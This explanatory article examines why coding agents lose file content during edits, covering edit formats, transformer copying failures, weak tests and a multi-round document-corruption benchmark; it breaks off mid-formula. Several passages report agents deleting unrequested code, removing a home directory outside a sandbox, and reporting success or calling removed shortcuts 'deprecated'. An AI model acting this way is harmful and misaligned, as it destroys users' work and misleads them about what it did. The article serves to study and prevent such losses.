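# Unintended deletions by language model agents: causes, edit formats and automated checks

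## How an agent changes a file and how content gets lost

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads files, changes them and runs commands until it has carried out a user's plain-language request. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent in the Cursor code editor. People also use these tools on prose documents, notes and configuration files. Sometimes the changed file is missing content that the user didn't ask to remove and that the task didn't require removing. This is an unintended deletion, and it can affect a comment, a line, a function or most of a file. The agent may still report success.

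HEMgreen (2026) described one such loss in *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it*, a post on Cursor's user forum. The project had a Makefile, a file of named shortcuts for routine commands, that was about 110 lines long. An agent adding shortcuts for database migrations committed a version of about 31 lines that had the new shortcuts but not the old ones. The commands for running the tests, starting the local Redis server and deploying the product stopped working. In the commit message, the agent described the removed shortcuts as "deprecated", though people were still using them. The change was part of a commit of some 62 files, where a reviewer could easily miss it. The cause is unknown. The user suspected that the agent either had not read the old file or had misunderstood it, but Cursor's staff never got the log that might have shown what happened.

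### From a request to a changed file

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot change a file on its own. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the usual definition of an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the software around the model. The model can only write a request for an action, which the harness then carries out.

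*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the cycle for OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words encoded as integers, and generates new tokens that form either a closing message to the user or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In Bolin's example, the agent reads a file with `cat README.md`, a shell command that prints the file, and the printed text goes into the next prompt.

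The model works from a copy of the file in its prompt. This copy takes up part of the context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call. The window covers both input and output, so a model that rewrites a long file needs room for both the original and the new copy. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which is not guaranteed to preserve a file's exact wording.

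Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the documentation for an editing tool that its Claude models can call, shows a small edit from start to finish. A user reports a syntax error in a file named primes.py. The model calls `view`, and the harness returns the file's 33 lines with numbers. The model finds a missing colon on line 19 and calls `str_replace` with the faulty line as it stands and the same line with the colon added, without outputting the other 32 lines. The harness searches the file for the old text, replaces it with the new text, saves the file and confirms that it made the replacement at exactly one location.

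### What an edit format is

The `str_replace` call is one example of an edit format, the form in which the model must write a change so that the harness can apply it. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, defined the idea as a pair of functions, Diff and Patch, that satisfy

Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′

Here C is the file before the change and C′ is the file as it should be afterwards. Diff turns the two versions into an edit, and Patch applies an edit to the old version. The equation means that applying the edit to C produces C′, character for character.

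That condition applies to the format and doesn't guarantee that any particular edit is correct, because C′ doesn't exist yet when an agent starts an edit. The model receives C and the request and writes an edit E directly, then the harness computes Patch(C, E). Content can be lost whenever E differs from the edit that Diff would have produced. It can also be lost if the harness has a bug that makes its implementation of Patch differ from what the format describes.

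Writing out the whole new file is a special case of the definition, in which Diff(C, C′) is C′ and Patch returns what the model wrote without using the old file. Any line of C that the model fails to write is therefore lost. In the `str_replace` format, Patch mechanically copies everything outside the quoted text from C, so it skips none of those lines.

### An invented example: payments.py

The file below is an invented example with three nearly identical public functions, each of which writes to an audit log. The line numbers on the left are not part of the file.

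```
 1  import audit
 2  import gateway
 3
 4
 5  def charge(payment_id, amount):
 6      request = {"type": "charge", "id": payment_id, "amount": amount}
 7      result = gateway.send(request)
 8      audit.log(request, result)
 9      return result
10
11
12  def refund(payment_id, amount):
13      request = {"type": "refund", "id": payment_id, "amount": amount}
14      result = gateway.send(request)
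15      audit.log(request, result)
16      return result
17
18
19  def void(payment_id):
20      request = {"type": "void", "id": payment_id}
21      result = gateway.send(request)
22      audit.log(request, result)
23      return result
```

Suppose a user asks the agent to "add a timeout parameter to refund", and `gateway.send` already accepts a timeout. A good edit changes two lines. Line 12 becomes `def refund(payment_id, amount, timeout=30):` and line 14 becomes `result = gateway.send(request, timeout=timeout)`. The default value keeps existing calls to `refund` working. The other 21 lines should stay unchanged.

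### Five ways to lose content

The simplest accident is skipping a line while copying. The model writes the whole file out again and gets `refund` right, but it leaves out line 8, the audit line in `charge`, even though the request had nothing to do with `charge`. The new file runs and customers still pay, but their charges no longer appear in the log.

A model may also write a placeholder in place of real content. It produces the new `refund` in full and then, where `void` used to be, a comment such as `# rest of the file unchanged`. A person would read that as shorthand, but a harness that writes the output to the file as is saves the comment and loses the function. *AI Started to be lazy, and diff is omitting code*, an older thread on Cursor's forum, describes this happening with comments like "(rest of the component)". *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports an early measurement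 by the makers of the coding tool Aider, who chose 89 refactoring tasks to provoke such comments. GPT-4 Turbo left them in 12 of the tasks. That model dates from 2023, so the result is not an estimate for current systems.

A model can also drop content from a region it replaces. Suppose the model quotes all of `refund`, lines 12 to 16, as the old text, and its new version has the timeout but no audit line. The harness removes five lines and inserts four. If the quoted text instead runs to the end of the file and the new text stops after `refund`, `void` is deleted too. This kind of loss happens in or right beside the code the model is rewriting, whereas a skip in copying can happen anywhere in the file. The distinction becomes less clear as the replaced region grows, and there is none when the region is the whole file. A user often cannot tell from the outside which kind of loss occurred.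 Either would explain what erdem_inaga reported in *Agent deletes existing code while making small edits*: when asked for a few new lines or a change to a single function, Google's agent Antigravity sometimes proposed diffs that removed large unrelated blocks.

Other deletions are deliberate. The model removes `void` as dead code, or the audit call as clutter. The edit is accurate, but the user didn't ask for it. Such deletions are the destructive form of over-editing, which means changing more than a request needs. A better edit format can't filter them out, because it must also allow the deletions that users want.

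Finally, the agent can destroy content without using an edit format. Most harnesses let the model run shell commands, and one command can discard uncommitted work in payments.py or remove the file's whole directory. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex at OpenAI, on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to Sottiaux, this most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach. The model tried to set HOME, the variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

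### Exposed regions, rejected edits and silent errors

One way to compare edit formats by the damage they allow is to look at the exposed region, meaning the lines that an edit in a given format can change or remove. This region can vary widely within a single harness. Gemini CLI's *File system tools reference* describes a `write_file` tool, which overwrites an existing file with whatever content the model supplies, and a `replace` tool, which swaps one quoted passage for another. For the timeout request, the exposed region depends on which tool the model chooses and how much it quotes, as follows.

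| Edit to payments.py | Lines exposed | Audit lines at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Write the whole file again | 23 | 8, 15 and 22 |
| Replace all of `refund` (lines 12 to 16) | 5 | 15 |
| Replace lines 12 to 14 | 3 | none |

A line inside the exposed region is deleted unless the model writes it again. The harness keeps every line outside that region, provided the edit is applied where the model intended.

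Editing tools can reject some wrong edits before they reach the disk. Suppose the model quotes only `result = gateway.send(request)` as the text to replace, and this text occurs on lines 7, 14 and 21. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers should return an error with the number of matches and a request for more context. They should also return an error when the quoted text does not occur at all. The `replace` tool in Gemini CLI also requires exactly one match unless the model explicitly allows several. After a rejected edit, the file stays as it was, and the model reads the error message and tries again with a longer quote, which takes another round of the loop.

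A harness without that check might change the first match. Then `charge` would contain `timeout=timeout`, although it has no variable of that name, and the next customer's payment would crash. This is a silent error, a wrong edit that the harness applies without warning. Edits by line number can easily cause worse ones. If the model gives line 15 instead of line 14, the new `gateway.send` call overwrites the audit line and the old call stays above it. The file is still valid Python, but every refund is now sent twice and neither is logged.

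Cheng and colleagues saw the same trade-off in experiments with small models. They applied line-numbered diffs with a tool that skipped the usual consistency checks. The tool accepted almost every edit, but a linter, a program that looks for errors in code without running it, then found significant damage. In *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation*, manteins described a similar problem in Antigravity that appears to come from the harness. An edit meant for lines 264 to 275 of a Japanese text was applied near line 98 and erased a different section. Another time, the tool reported success on a file that it had damaged. Support staff could not reproduce the fault, so its cause remains unknown.

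When an agent outputs a whole file, the harness can't tell an incomplete file from a complete one without a separate check, because any text could be a valid new file. Some harnesses add such a check. The open-source agent koda-core searches replacement text for phrases like "rest of code" in order to catch them, according to a comment in its source code, before one "silently replaces real code with a comment". Edits that fail the check are rejected, but it covers only this kind of loss.

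### Why passing tests do not show that nothing was lost

Developers usually check an agent's work by running the project's automated tests. A test can catch a deletion only if it runs the affected code and checks the effect. For example, a test that calls `refund` and asserts that the result is "ok" still passes after line 15 is deleted. It also passes if the whole `void` function is deleted, because Python doesn't look up a function until a line that calls it runs.

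Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, ran a similar experiment on 21 open-source Java projects. They removed the entire body of functions that the tests ran, put in a fixed return value where the function needed one, and ran the tests again. No test failed for 2,540 of the 28,808 functions (9%), and the share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects. In one case, a class wrote the same data to two outputs, and its test checked that the outputs were equal. The test still passed with the writing code removed because both outputs were empty.

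Tests ran all 28,808 of those functions. Excluding Amazon's software kit, which is large enough to dominate the totals, the tests in the other 20 projects ran only about 53% of all functions. The team reviewed 101 of the undetected functions with the projects' developers, who thought only 30 were worth the effort of better tests.

Tests can also miss smaller changes. In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) forced individual yes-or-no decisions in the code of eleven Java projects to go the other way. No test failed for 18% of the outcomes that tests had exercised. In a sample of 22 such outcomes, about a third of the changes were harmless because they left the program's results the same.

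The most direct evidence on agents comes from *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, in which Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined patches that had already passed the tests for their tasks. The researchers undid each block of changed code separately and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, an average of 11% of the code blocks in a patch made no difference to the test results. But when the researchers tried extra inputs on these blocks, 89% of them did change what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an exception. The researchers also planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code, and the regression tests already in the same test files caught 45.6% of these bugs.

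Agents often write their own tests, but these are of limited help. In one task from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes mail, and the checks in it still held after the researchers replaced the function's whole body with `return 0`. *SWE Atlas* found that agents test what a function should do but rarely test what should stay unchanged. Goel and colleagues found that the tests agents added caught 68.1% of planted bugs overall, but only 31.2% of those in code that the task had not needed.

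## Why models make mistakes when copying text in front of them

A language model copies a file from its prompt by predicting the new version one token at a time, whereas an ordinary file copy duplicates the bytes, whatever they are. The original text in the prompt only makes some tokens more likely than others, and at every step the model has to work out again how far through the file it is.

Models get plenty of practice at copying during training. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text for training models, had appeared earlier in the same stretch of about 4,000 tokens. Copying usually works, and when it fails, the model has most likely lost track of its position in the text.

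### Two ways to find the next token

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, each containing attention heads. A head scores the earlier tokens against the current one and passes on information mainly from those with the highest scores. The model can copy correctly only if some head scores the right source token highest.

A model can find the next token to copy by its position. If the source is n tokens long and b tokens of other text separate it from the copy, each source token lies exactly n + b tokens before its copy. An attention head that attended that far back could copy any text. But n varies between files, so the model must either compute the distance or count each token's place from a landmark such as the start of the file.

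The other way is by matching. The model looks in the source for the last few tokens it wrote, then writes whatever came next there. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes how two heads can do this together. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attaches to each token a record of the token before it. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token with those records and copies the token whose record matches. For example, if the model has just written `gateway`, the record attached to `.send` in the source matches, and `.send` becomes more likely.

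*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that some induction heads match on more than one preceding token. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) still treats this pairing of heads as the standard account. Causal evidence also supports it. When Veitsman and colleagues disabled the induction heads in pretrained models, the models could no longer reliably copy strings in which no token repeated. Disabling the heads that retrieve the token *before* a match made almost no difference.

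Real models also have other mechanisms for copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy the next token from heads that copy whole words. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports long-range heads that choose between earlier occurrences using content that comparing the last few tokens would miss. This should make a model less likely than a plain text search to pick the wrong occurrence.

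### How a wrong match could delete a function

Matching on recent tokens works only if those tokens occur once in the source. In payments.py, the invented example file with the functions `charge`, `refund` and `void`, they often occur three times. The failure described next is inferred from this mechanism, not taken from a recorded case.

Suppose a model is writing out the whole file to add a timeout to `refund`. It has just finished that function, whose last two lines are `audit.log(request, result)` and `return result`. All three functions in the old file end with these two lines, but what follows them is different each time.

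| Place matched in the old file | What comes next there | Result if the model follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Line 9, end of `charge` | `def refund` | The file has `refund` twice |
| Line 16, end of `refund` | `def void` | Correct copy |
| Line 23, end of `void` | End of the file | `void` is missing |

A longer match would normally identify the function being copied, because the line that builds `request` is different in each one. But the new line 14, `result = gateway.send(request, timeout=timeout)`, appears nowhere in the old file. An exact match running backwards from the end of `refund` therefore stops at that line, and the lines after it are the same in all three functions. The model then needs another cue, such as its position or the name `refund` a few lines up.

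A model can also drop a function from the middle of the file in the same way. Suppose the timeout belongs in `charge` instead. In the old file, the sequence `return result`, two blank lines and `def` is followed by `refund` in one place and by `void` in another. If the model writes `void` after `charge`, it skips all of `refund` and then copies the rest of the file perfectly. Every later token has a good match in the old file, so nothing prompts the model to go back to the missing function.

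A current model would be unlikely to make this mistake in a 23-line file. The risk should grow with the number of near-identical blocks and the length of the file, and researchers have tested both.

### Copying repetitive strings

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, gave two copying tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus in June 2026. In the first, binary copy, the model had to reproduce a string made of only two symbols. In one version, 95% of the symbols were the letter a and the rest were b. In another, the researchers started with a single symbol and repeatedly joined the string to a copy of itself with a random symbol in between, which produced long passages that recurred with small differences. The strings ran from 128 to about 4,000 symbols.

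The second task looks more like office work. The model received a list of readings from a simulated experiment, such as a pendulum or a triangle wave, and had to rewrite it as a Python list. Each list repeated a cycle of 2 to 10 readings until it had 200, 300, 400 or 500 values.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, even though every input fit easily in their context windows. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%.

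To separate repetition from length, the researchers then held the length at 1,000 symbols. They built each string by repeating a block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols and flipping each symbol with some probability p. In a block of m symbols, the chance that the whole block survives unflipped is

(1 − p)^m

With blocks of four, a flip rate of 2% leaves about 92% of the blocks intact, while a rate of 20% leaves about 41%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately as more blocks stayed intact, at every block length. This would be expected if the models were partly relying on local matches. Repetition in the string would not affect the accuracy of a model that simply counted positions.

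Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Copying Under Repetition*. Frontier models copied random letters almost flawlessly, but when copying long runs of the same letter, they sometimes wrote far too many or stopped early. Every stretch of text within such a run looks the same, so a model can't tell from the last few tokens when to stop. For an agent rewriting a file, stopping early is the more dangerous error because everything after that point is lost.

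Wen and colleagues got these results with Gemini's thinking set to low and thinking turned off for DeepSeek and Qwen. The models also had to write out the copies themselves, whereas an agent with a shell could have copied the strings exactly with one command.

### Why models do not simply count positions

A transformer can copy by position, but it needs more than one layer. Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer with a shift-invariant positional encoding can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. A shift-invariant encoding gives the model only the distances between tokens. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which most leading models use, is shift-invariant. It rotates each token's vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The correct distance, n + b, changes with the length of the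 string, and a one-layer model has no earlier layer in which to compute it.

The researchers proved that a two-layer RoPE transformer of fixed width can copy every binary string up to a length on the order of ρ²/log ρ, where ρ is a limit on the overall size of the model's parameters. The first layer can record each token's position, and the second can use that record to find the token to copy. Large models have many more layers, so they probably have the capacity to copy, but training seems to steer them towards something else.

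The team trained a two-layer model on strings of up to 100 symbols and looked at its attention on a string it had copied wrongly. In the first layer, some attention went to the marker tokens around the source, which a position-based method would use to keep track of its place. Other attention followed local matches. In the final layer, the model attended to the correct source token but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens nearby. On strings longer than any in training, the attention to the markers broke down.

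Wen and colleagues conclude that the model mixes both methods, so extra length disrupts its tracking of position and repetition disrupts its matching. This is direct evidence only about a tiny model. For GPT-5.5 and the others, the explanation rests on the pattern of their errors, because their attention is not open to inspection.

The team's proposed remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row number and a column number instead of a single position. A line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. If the source is on one line and the copy is on the next, each source token is in the same column as its copy, or a fixed number of columns away, however long the string is. The researchers pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models with each encoding and fine-tuned them on binary strings of up to about 1,000 symbols.

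| Exact copies (%) | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

The two models scored about the same on common-sense questions, so general language ability did not suffer. But each test string fills a single line, while source files span many lines. When a model copies a 300-line file, the matching line is about 300 rows back, so the distance in rows again depends on the length of the file. The published results don't show whether 2D-RoPE would help much in this case.

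Guo and colleagues pursued the same goal by recording each token's distance from the start of the source, or from the start of the copy, as remainders after division by several small primes. Remainders after division by 5 and 7, for instance, distinguish all distances below 35. Models trained this way copied almost perfectly up to a length of 5,005, the product of the primes used. Models using the standard encodings in the comparison lost accuracy on repetitive strings even near their training lengths.

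### Long lists of distinct numbers

Copying errors also have causes other than repetition. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to write Python code that assigned each number in a given list to its own variable. Each number had 20 decimal places. They ran 2,200 trials at each list length and measured the share of numbers that appeared, digit for digit, anywhere in the output.

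| Numbers to copy | Mean share found | Complete runs | Runs with none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.5% | 909 of 2,200 | not reported |
| 300 | 15.7% | 0 | 45% |
| 500 | 7.1% | 0 | 57% |

The best model, gpt-oss-120b, was perfect in every run with 100 numbers, but with 500, its best run contained 271. Haque and colleagues attribute the drop to poor tracking of which numbers the model has already written. The experiment can't establish that, because the best runs cluster around 260 to 270 numbers, which would also fit a cap on output length, and the team had no record of output lengths to check. Some runs contained no correct numbers at all, and in those the model seems to have abandoned the task rather than made copying mistakes.

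Even so, the outcome matters to users of such a model because incomplete code of this kind can run and return a sum with no sign that half the data is missing. The check was also lenient in ignoring duplicated numbers and changes of order.

### Where errors begin in ordinary-looking text

Veitsman and colleagues looked for the same weakness in text that resembles prose. They generated roughly 500-token paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler, and asked Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to copy them. They chose filler because a model can't use its meaning to predict what comes next.

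The researchers aligned each copy with its original and marked where each error began. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it in different parts of the paragraph. In every model tested, almost all errors began at ambiguous tokens. This is weaker support for the matching account if such tokens are common, and they may be very common in filler text cut into word fragments. The analysis also left out copies whose length was far from the original's, so it provides little evidence about large truncations. In the remaining copies, some errors were deletions and others were insertions. Occasionally an insertion kept growing and the model never returned to the original text.

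Forward copying was nearly perfect on shorter strings of up to 50 letters and digits, even when characters repeated. The models also copied passages from recent research papers without error.

A further test used a git log, which lists the changes in a software project and identifies each one by a code called a hash. Llama 3 models could list the hashes almost perfectly in the order given, but did worse in reverse order, which a developer needs when reapplying changes from oldest to newest. The Qwen models couldn't do the task in either direction. Induction heads retrieve what comes after a match, so they help only with forward copying. Models contain weaker circuits for copying backwards, though fine-tuning can strengthen them. Reversing a changelog or a list of database migrations is therefore harder for an agent than copying it.

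### Stopping in the right place

An agent often needs to copy only part of a text, so it also has to stop at the right point. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this from legal contracts, scientific articles, Python code and random strings formatted like private keys. The model had to find a requested passage and reproduce it exactly. Apart from harmless differences in spacing, a single wrong character counted as failure.

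The main experiments used three small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B, which made two common errors. In mid-span drift, the model replaces a token in the middle of the passage with a plausible alternative. For example, one model changed `IPv` to `Ipv` within a key. In a boundary overrun, the model keeps copying past the end of the passage. A model also stopped too early when asked for a complete laboratory procedure, copying only the first sentence and omitting the next one, which described the control cells.

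Zhang and colleagues traced these errors to moments when the model was nearly undecided. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The source margin compares the next token in the source, x_j, with its strongest rival:

Δ = o[x_j] − max o[v], over all tokens v ≠ x_j

Here o[v] is the logit of token v. If the source token scores 9.0 and the highest-scoring alternative scores 9.2, the margin is −0.2, and a model that always picks the top-scoring token departs from the source. Most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins. Drift tended to occur where the margin was slightly below zero. Overruns tended to occur where the passage had already ended but the margin was slightly above zero.

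The team's remedy, CopyGen, uses copy-constrained decoding. It intervenes while the model chooses tokens and leaves the model itself unchanged. When the last few output tokens match the source, a small trained component decides whether to start copying, and another proposes how many tokens to copy. The model then scores the proposed tokens one at a time. A third component adds a learned correction to each token's margin, and CopyGen outputs the proposed tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin is zero or less.

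| Exact matches (%) | Three small models | The same with CopyGen | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7 | 23.6 | 56.0 |
| Scientific articles | 62.3 | 86.4 | 77.2 |
| Python code | 76.9 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Random keys | 54.5 | 88.4 | 99.2 |

On average, CopyGen raised the small models' score from 51.9% to 70.3%. It also made them about 15 times faster, since it can output a long stretch of text in one step. A cruder version that added 1 to every margin barely helped, because a drift and a genuine ending can have the same margin but need opposite corrections.

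Ordinary fine-tuning on the benchmark's tasks did considerably better, at 91.3%, and the combination reached 95.2%. Some of these failures may not be copying errors, however. The contract task also required the model to select the right clauses and put them in a structured format. Fine-tuning raised the average on that task from 13.7% to 95.0%, so much of the original difficulty was probably in selecting and formatting the clauses.

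CopyGen has limits as a protection for files. It needs access to a model's internal states, which someone using a closed model through an API doesn't have. It also finds its place in the source by matching recent output, so at the end of `refund` in payments.py it would find the same three candidates as an induction head and would have to use the model's own scores to choose among them.

### Which real files resemble the hard cases

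DeepSeek V4 Pro reproduced 99.2% of the random keys and 97.4% of the code passages in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, but failed on many of the repetitive strings in Wen and colleagues' study. The tasks differ in other ways too, including length, but the contrast fits the idea that distinctive text is easy to copy because each short stretch of it occurs only once. Most prose and much hand-written code is distinctive in this way, so the low scores on binary strings can't serve as an error rate for everyday edits, and neither can the scores of small or older open models.

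Some files resemble the hard cases. Haque and colleagues name allowlists (lists of permitted users or addresses), cryptographic constants, test vectors and sensor calibration tables, where one missing entry can change what a system permits or measures. Repetition is also common in configuration files that define dozens of similar services, test suites whose cases differ by one value, logs and tables of periodic readings, and contracts with parallel clauses. No study here tested whole files of these kinds, but the text just before a given point in them often appears in several other places, which caused errors in the experiments.

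A model that has just written `def refund` has a cue to its place in the file, because that name belongs to only one function. By the end of a long function, though, the name may be hundreds of tokens back, and the nearest lines may be the same error handling and `return` statement that end every other function in the file. Reviewers should therefore look for missing text first where one block ends and a similar one begins.

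## How losses build up in long documents and repeated edits

Agents often edit the same file many times. Each edit starts from the last saved version, so a line that an agent drops on Monday is already missing when a model edits the file on Tuesday. Losses too small to notice in one edit could add up over weeks of work.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft measured this growth in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026). They tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, subtitles, sheet music, crystallography files and Python code. It contains 310 sets of real documents, about six of each kind and most of them 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

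### One round trip through a ledger

Checking an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with. The benchmark has 2,125 editing tasks, and to avoid writing a correct version for each, the researchers paired every instruction with its inverse. A model carries out the instruction, then undoes it in a fresh session. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original document.

One of the documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first has to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. In the new session, it has to merge these files into a single ledger in date order. It has only the split files to work from, so if it left out a taxi fare while splitting, it can't put the fare back. The next round trip, perhaps converting the amounts to euros and back, starts from the shorter ledger.

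A program written for each kind of document then compares the result with the original by content. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which carry 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g costs nothing, but turning 200 g of butter into 800 g lowers the score sharply. The reconstruction score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the version after k/2 round trips, and sim is the comparison program's result, from 0 to 1. The main experiment ran for ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Most documents had fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks came up more than once.

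The method can miss some errors. If the model files the taxi fare under office supplies, the merge still puts it back in its place by date, and the score can be perfect. The scores may also be somewhat too high because a half-finished edit is easier to undo than a complete one. GPT 5.4, acting as a judge, classified 16.7% of 12,409 sampled steps as only partly carried out.

### Scores after 20 interactions

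In the main experiment, the models had no tools. They received all the files in the prompt and wrote out the changed files, so the experiment mainly tests whole-file regeneration. The table shows percentage scores for six of the 19 models. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large drop |
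|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The loss averaged about 50 points across all 19 models and about 25 for the three best. The paper's abstract describes the 25-point loss as corrupting 25% of document content, which is imprecise because the score weights some parts of a document more heavily than others.

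A short test would not have shown some of these differences. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

Losses compounded more slowly than they would have at a constant rate. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 after one round trip. If every round trip had preserved the same share of the document, it would have scored about 56 after ten (0.943¹⁰), but it scored 71.5. One reason is that the average mixes documents that barely changed with others that were badly damaged. Another is that repeating a task does less harm than starting a new one. In a separate experiment on 50 of the domains, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after ten round trips of the same task and 66.9 when the tasks varied.

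Scores kept falling in longer runs, though more slowly. Over 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell 13.5 points between the 10th and the 50th and another 7.5 by the 100th, ending at 58.7.

### Most of the loss comes from a few large failures

Although the averages declined smoothly, most of the loss came from sudden drops in individual documents. Laban and colleagues called a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures accounted for at least 80% of the loss in every model, and for up to 97% in the weakest. In many other round trips, the document came back almost intact.

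Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all ten round trips without a critical failure in 62% of its runs. Critical failures lowered its score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs, so the 38% of runs that had any must have lost about 50 points on average. The same calculation gives similar figures for Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4. Better models mostly have critical failures less often or later, but the failures are not much smaller.

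Losses were similarly uneven when Haque and colleagues asked models to copy lists of numbers into code. With 300 numbers to copy, the median run of gpt-oss-20b contained 214 of them, but a quarter of its runs contained none.

A clean result after the first few edits is weak evidence that later edits will also be clean. With Claude 4.6 Opus, about 14% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, and half had one by the tenth.

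### Longer files and irrelevant files

To test the effect of document size, Laban and colleagues took a document of about 10,000 tokens from each of five domains, such as calendars and playlists. They made shorter versions by removing entries evenly, then had GPT 5.4 carry out the same edits on every version.

| Document size (tokens) | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
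| 1,000 | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 2,000 | 98.4 | 89.9 |
| 4,000 | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 6,000 | 98.7 | 72.3 |
| 8,000 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| 10,000 | 90.1 | 59.9 |

After one round trip (two interactions), scores did not fall consistently as documents got longer, which is to be expected with five documents per size. After ten round trips, every increase in size came with a lower score. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten.

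Longer documents seem to lose a little more in each round trip, and the losses accumulate. That would be enough to explain the researchers' figures, although they concluded that document size and number of interactions multiply each other's effects. A penalty of 0.7 points in each of ten round trips would add up to 7 points, about twice what they found.

A single output can also become less accurate as it gets longer. If the chance of copying one number correctly were a fixed q, a list of N numbers would be complete with probability q^N. In Haque and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b's runs with 100 numbers were flawless, so with a fixed q it should usually have managed 300, but it never did. Accuracy per number must therefore have fallen as the lists grew, unless something cut the output short.

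Irrelevant files in the prompt also increased the losses. Every set of documents in DELEGATE-52 comes with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which are files on a related subject that the task doesn't need. For Hack Club's ledger, they include the organisation's reimbursement policy and its chart of accounts. Without the distractors, GPT 5.4's score was 0.4 points higher after two interactions and 6.3 points higher after 20 (77.8 instead of 71.5). GPT 5.2 gained 8.4 points and GPT 4.1 gained 2.8. The size experiment had no distractors, so they didn't contribute to its losses.

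### Why Python files survived

Python was the only domain where most models scored at least 98 after 20 interactions, the score at which the researchers considered a model ready to work unsupervised. Seventeen of the 19 models reached it in Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached it in 11 of the 52 domains.

Laban and colleagues point out that developers can train models on code with automatic checks, which are harder to build for recipes or fiction. That may explain the Python result, though the experiment didn't test it. The Python score also comes from about six sets of fairly short files, so it doesn't rule out losses in a large codebase.

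Across all domains, GPT 5.2 did better on documents with more repetition and worse on those closer to ordinary prose. Repetition caused errors in the copying experiments of Wen and colleagues, but the documents in DELEGATE-52 contain little repetition by comparison. Even in the most repetitive category, science and engineering, only about 7% of five-word sequences occurred more than once. Modest repetition is probably a sign that a document is structured data, which models handle well. The effect of repetition was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

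Tasks that involved splitting and merging files or sorting entries into categories scored lower than tasks with many local changes, but again the correlations were weak. Scores fell more clearly as tasks combined more types of operation, from 94.0 for one type to 82.6 for five.

### How much of the loss is deletion

A low reconstruction score can mean that content is missing or that it is wrong. To separate the two, the researchers counted the main elements of each document, such as ledger entries or recipe steps. If the original has n_ref elements and the result has n_gen, then

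coverage = min(n_gen / n_ref, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

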